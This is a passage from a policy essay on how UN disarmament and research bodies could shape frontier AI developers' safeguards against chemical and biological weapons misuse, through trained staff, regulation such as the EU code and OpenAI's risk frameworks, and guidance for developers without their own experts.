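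This is difficult for a hospital laboratory trying to identify a virus during an outbreak, when an application may take too long. The laboratories that UNICRI's partners run could tell Anthropic which questions the filters wrongly block and how the delay affects their work. Anthropic could weigh that against the danger of answering those questions, instead of relying mostly on complaints from its customers, who are likely to be in richer countries.

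### Influence through students and staff

A UN project can also reach a company through the people it trains. UNODA and SIPRI taught perhaps 100 students in person. If one in 20 went on to work for a frontier developer, that would be five people, of whom perhaps one or two would work on safety. Even a junior engineer who raises misuse in a design meeting may change a product more than a report that nobody in the room has read. But the project has published nothing on where its students went, so this effect is unconfirmed.

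The handbook could reach more people than the workshops did, because a lecturer may use it with a new class every year, but it teaches only a general method.

People who change jobs can carry more specialised knowledge. A UNIDIR researcher who joined a company's safety team would know how past weapons programmes worked and whom to call at the OPCW, though the company's framework would not cite this influence. Someone who moved the other way could teach diplomats what a test score means. UNIDIR's frozen pay makes moves to companies much more likely, so the UN could lose the few people it has who understand both AI and weapons. Secondments would be fairer because each side gets its employee back, but a UN body would have to keep a company's employee away from any work that affected the company.

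### Influence through rules

Research can influence developers more strongly through laws, as OpenAI's two frameworks show. In 2025, under its own definition, OpenAI counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2026 framework, which it designed to satisfy lawmakers, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet only the 2026 threshold.

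The legal framework also groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones again. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research in 2025. The change is partly cosmetic, because OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and its risk levels describe only those. But OpenAI now has to account for all four types of weapon in a document that regulators read.

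One of the rules behind the 2026 framework is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU also funded UNODA and SIPRI's teaching project, but the dates do not support a direct link between that project and OpenAI's new definition, because the EU published the code in July 2025, the same month as the project's handbook and four months before its policy report. Different EU officials were also responsible, with the diplomatic service proposing the project and the European Commission overseeing the code. Someone may have passed on what UNODA and SIPRI heard at their roundtables, but there is no public evidence of it.

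The UN bodies could still influence the rules when the EU or California revises them. OpenAI has promised to review the newer framework at least once a year, taking account of changes in the law and regulators' guidance. If UNIDIR persuaded the Commission that a test of chemical knowledge should cover easily stolen industrial chemicals, OpenAI would have to respond even if it didn't know UNIDIR's work. Persuading the Commission would probably have more effect than sending the same paper to OpenAI.

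Rules also have limits, because a company might do no more than the law requires and the EU's code is voluntary. Companies also make commitments that go beyond the rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic has promised to keep filters, access controls and security measures on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

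### Developers with no experts of their own

The UN bodies may be most useful to developers that the advisers to OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve. A university group in Brazil that builds a protein-design model probably cannot pay a biosecurity firm to test it. A Chinese company can hire biologists, but it is unlikely to get the help that CAISI gives OpenAI, because that partnership depends on cooperation between allies. Both could read a UN report, and the Chinese company might find it politically easier to follow UN advice than American advice.

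AI developers have little else to read on the subject. Boulanin and colleagues found that civil society material on responsible AI is mostly in English and, outside a few subjects such as weapons risk, seldom links responsible AI to peace and security. A ten-page guide on when to ask a biologist for help, published in all six official UN languages, would cost little compared with the €1.8 million teaching project and could reach developers who will never come to Geneva.

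But a guide would not replace testing. The Brazilian group might learn from it that a model could propose new toxins, then find that nobody nearby is qualified to check for this. UNODA or UNICRI would need to pair the guide with a list of specialists who had agreed to answer questions, or persuade a national institute to test foreign models. Persuading an institute would be difficult, because few governments would want to spend public money on another country's developer and most developers would be reluctant to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government.

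### Whether UN bodies should aim at developers at all

Some people would say that none of this is the UN's job. Its members are states, which can make laws that companies have to obey, and OpenAI's new definition of severe harm suggests that this works. UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI have small staffs and less money than before. Working on a company's threat model would leave them less time for the Biological Weapons Convention, where no American biosecurity firm could take their place. Companies might also use a meeting with the UN to look responsible, as Brehm warned they could with codes of ethics.

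This is a good argument about priorities, because a government that understands the risk can bind every developer in its territory, while a developer can change only its own models. If UNIDIR can write only one paper on AI and biological weapons, that paper should be for the people negotiating the convention.

But this argument goes too far if it means ignoring developers. Guterres promised in 2018 that the UN would work with scientists, engineers and industry, so UNODA at least has been asked to do so. Most states also have no law on dangerous AI models and may not have one for years. Meanwhile, companies are making choices such as whether to prepare for attacks that kill 50 people or only those that kill thousands. People in countries that had no say in the California or EU rules have as much at stake in these choices as Americans do.

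The UN bodies could sometimes serve both diplomats and developers with the same paper. UNIDIR could write for diplomats and add a two-page annex for developers that lists the paper's main claims about weapons, the evidence for each, how sure the authors are and the date. A safety team could check its threat model against the list in an afternoon. UNIDIR could send the annex to the Frontier Model Forum and the national institutes, which already have the developers' attention.

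UN staff could also study developers on behalf of governments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their chemical and biological tests of three models, using only published reports and a reporting framework called STREAM. UNIDIR could do the same each year for more developers, including Chinese companies. Diplomats would learn which developers explain their tests properly, and a company that was rated poorly would have a reason to read the report.
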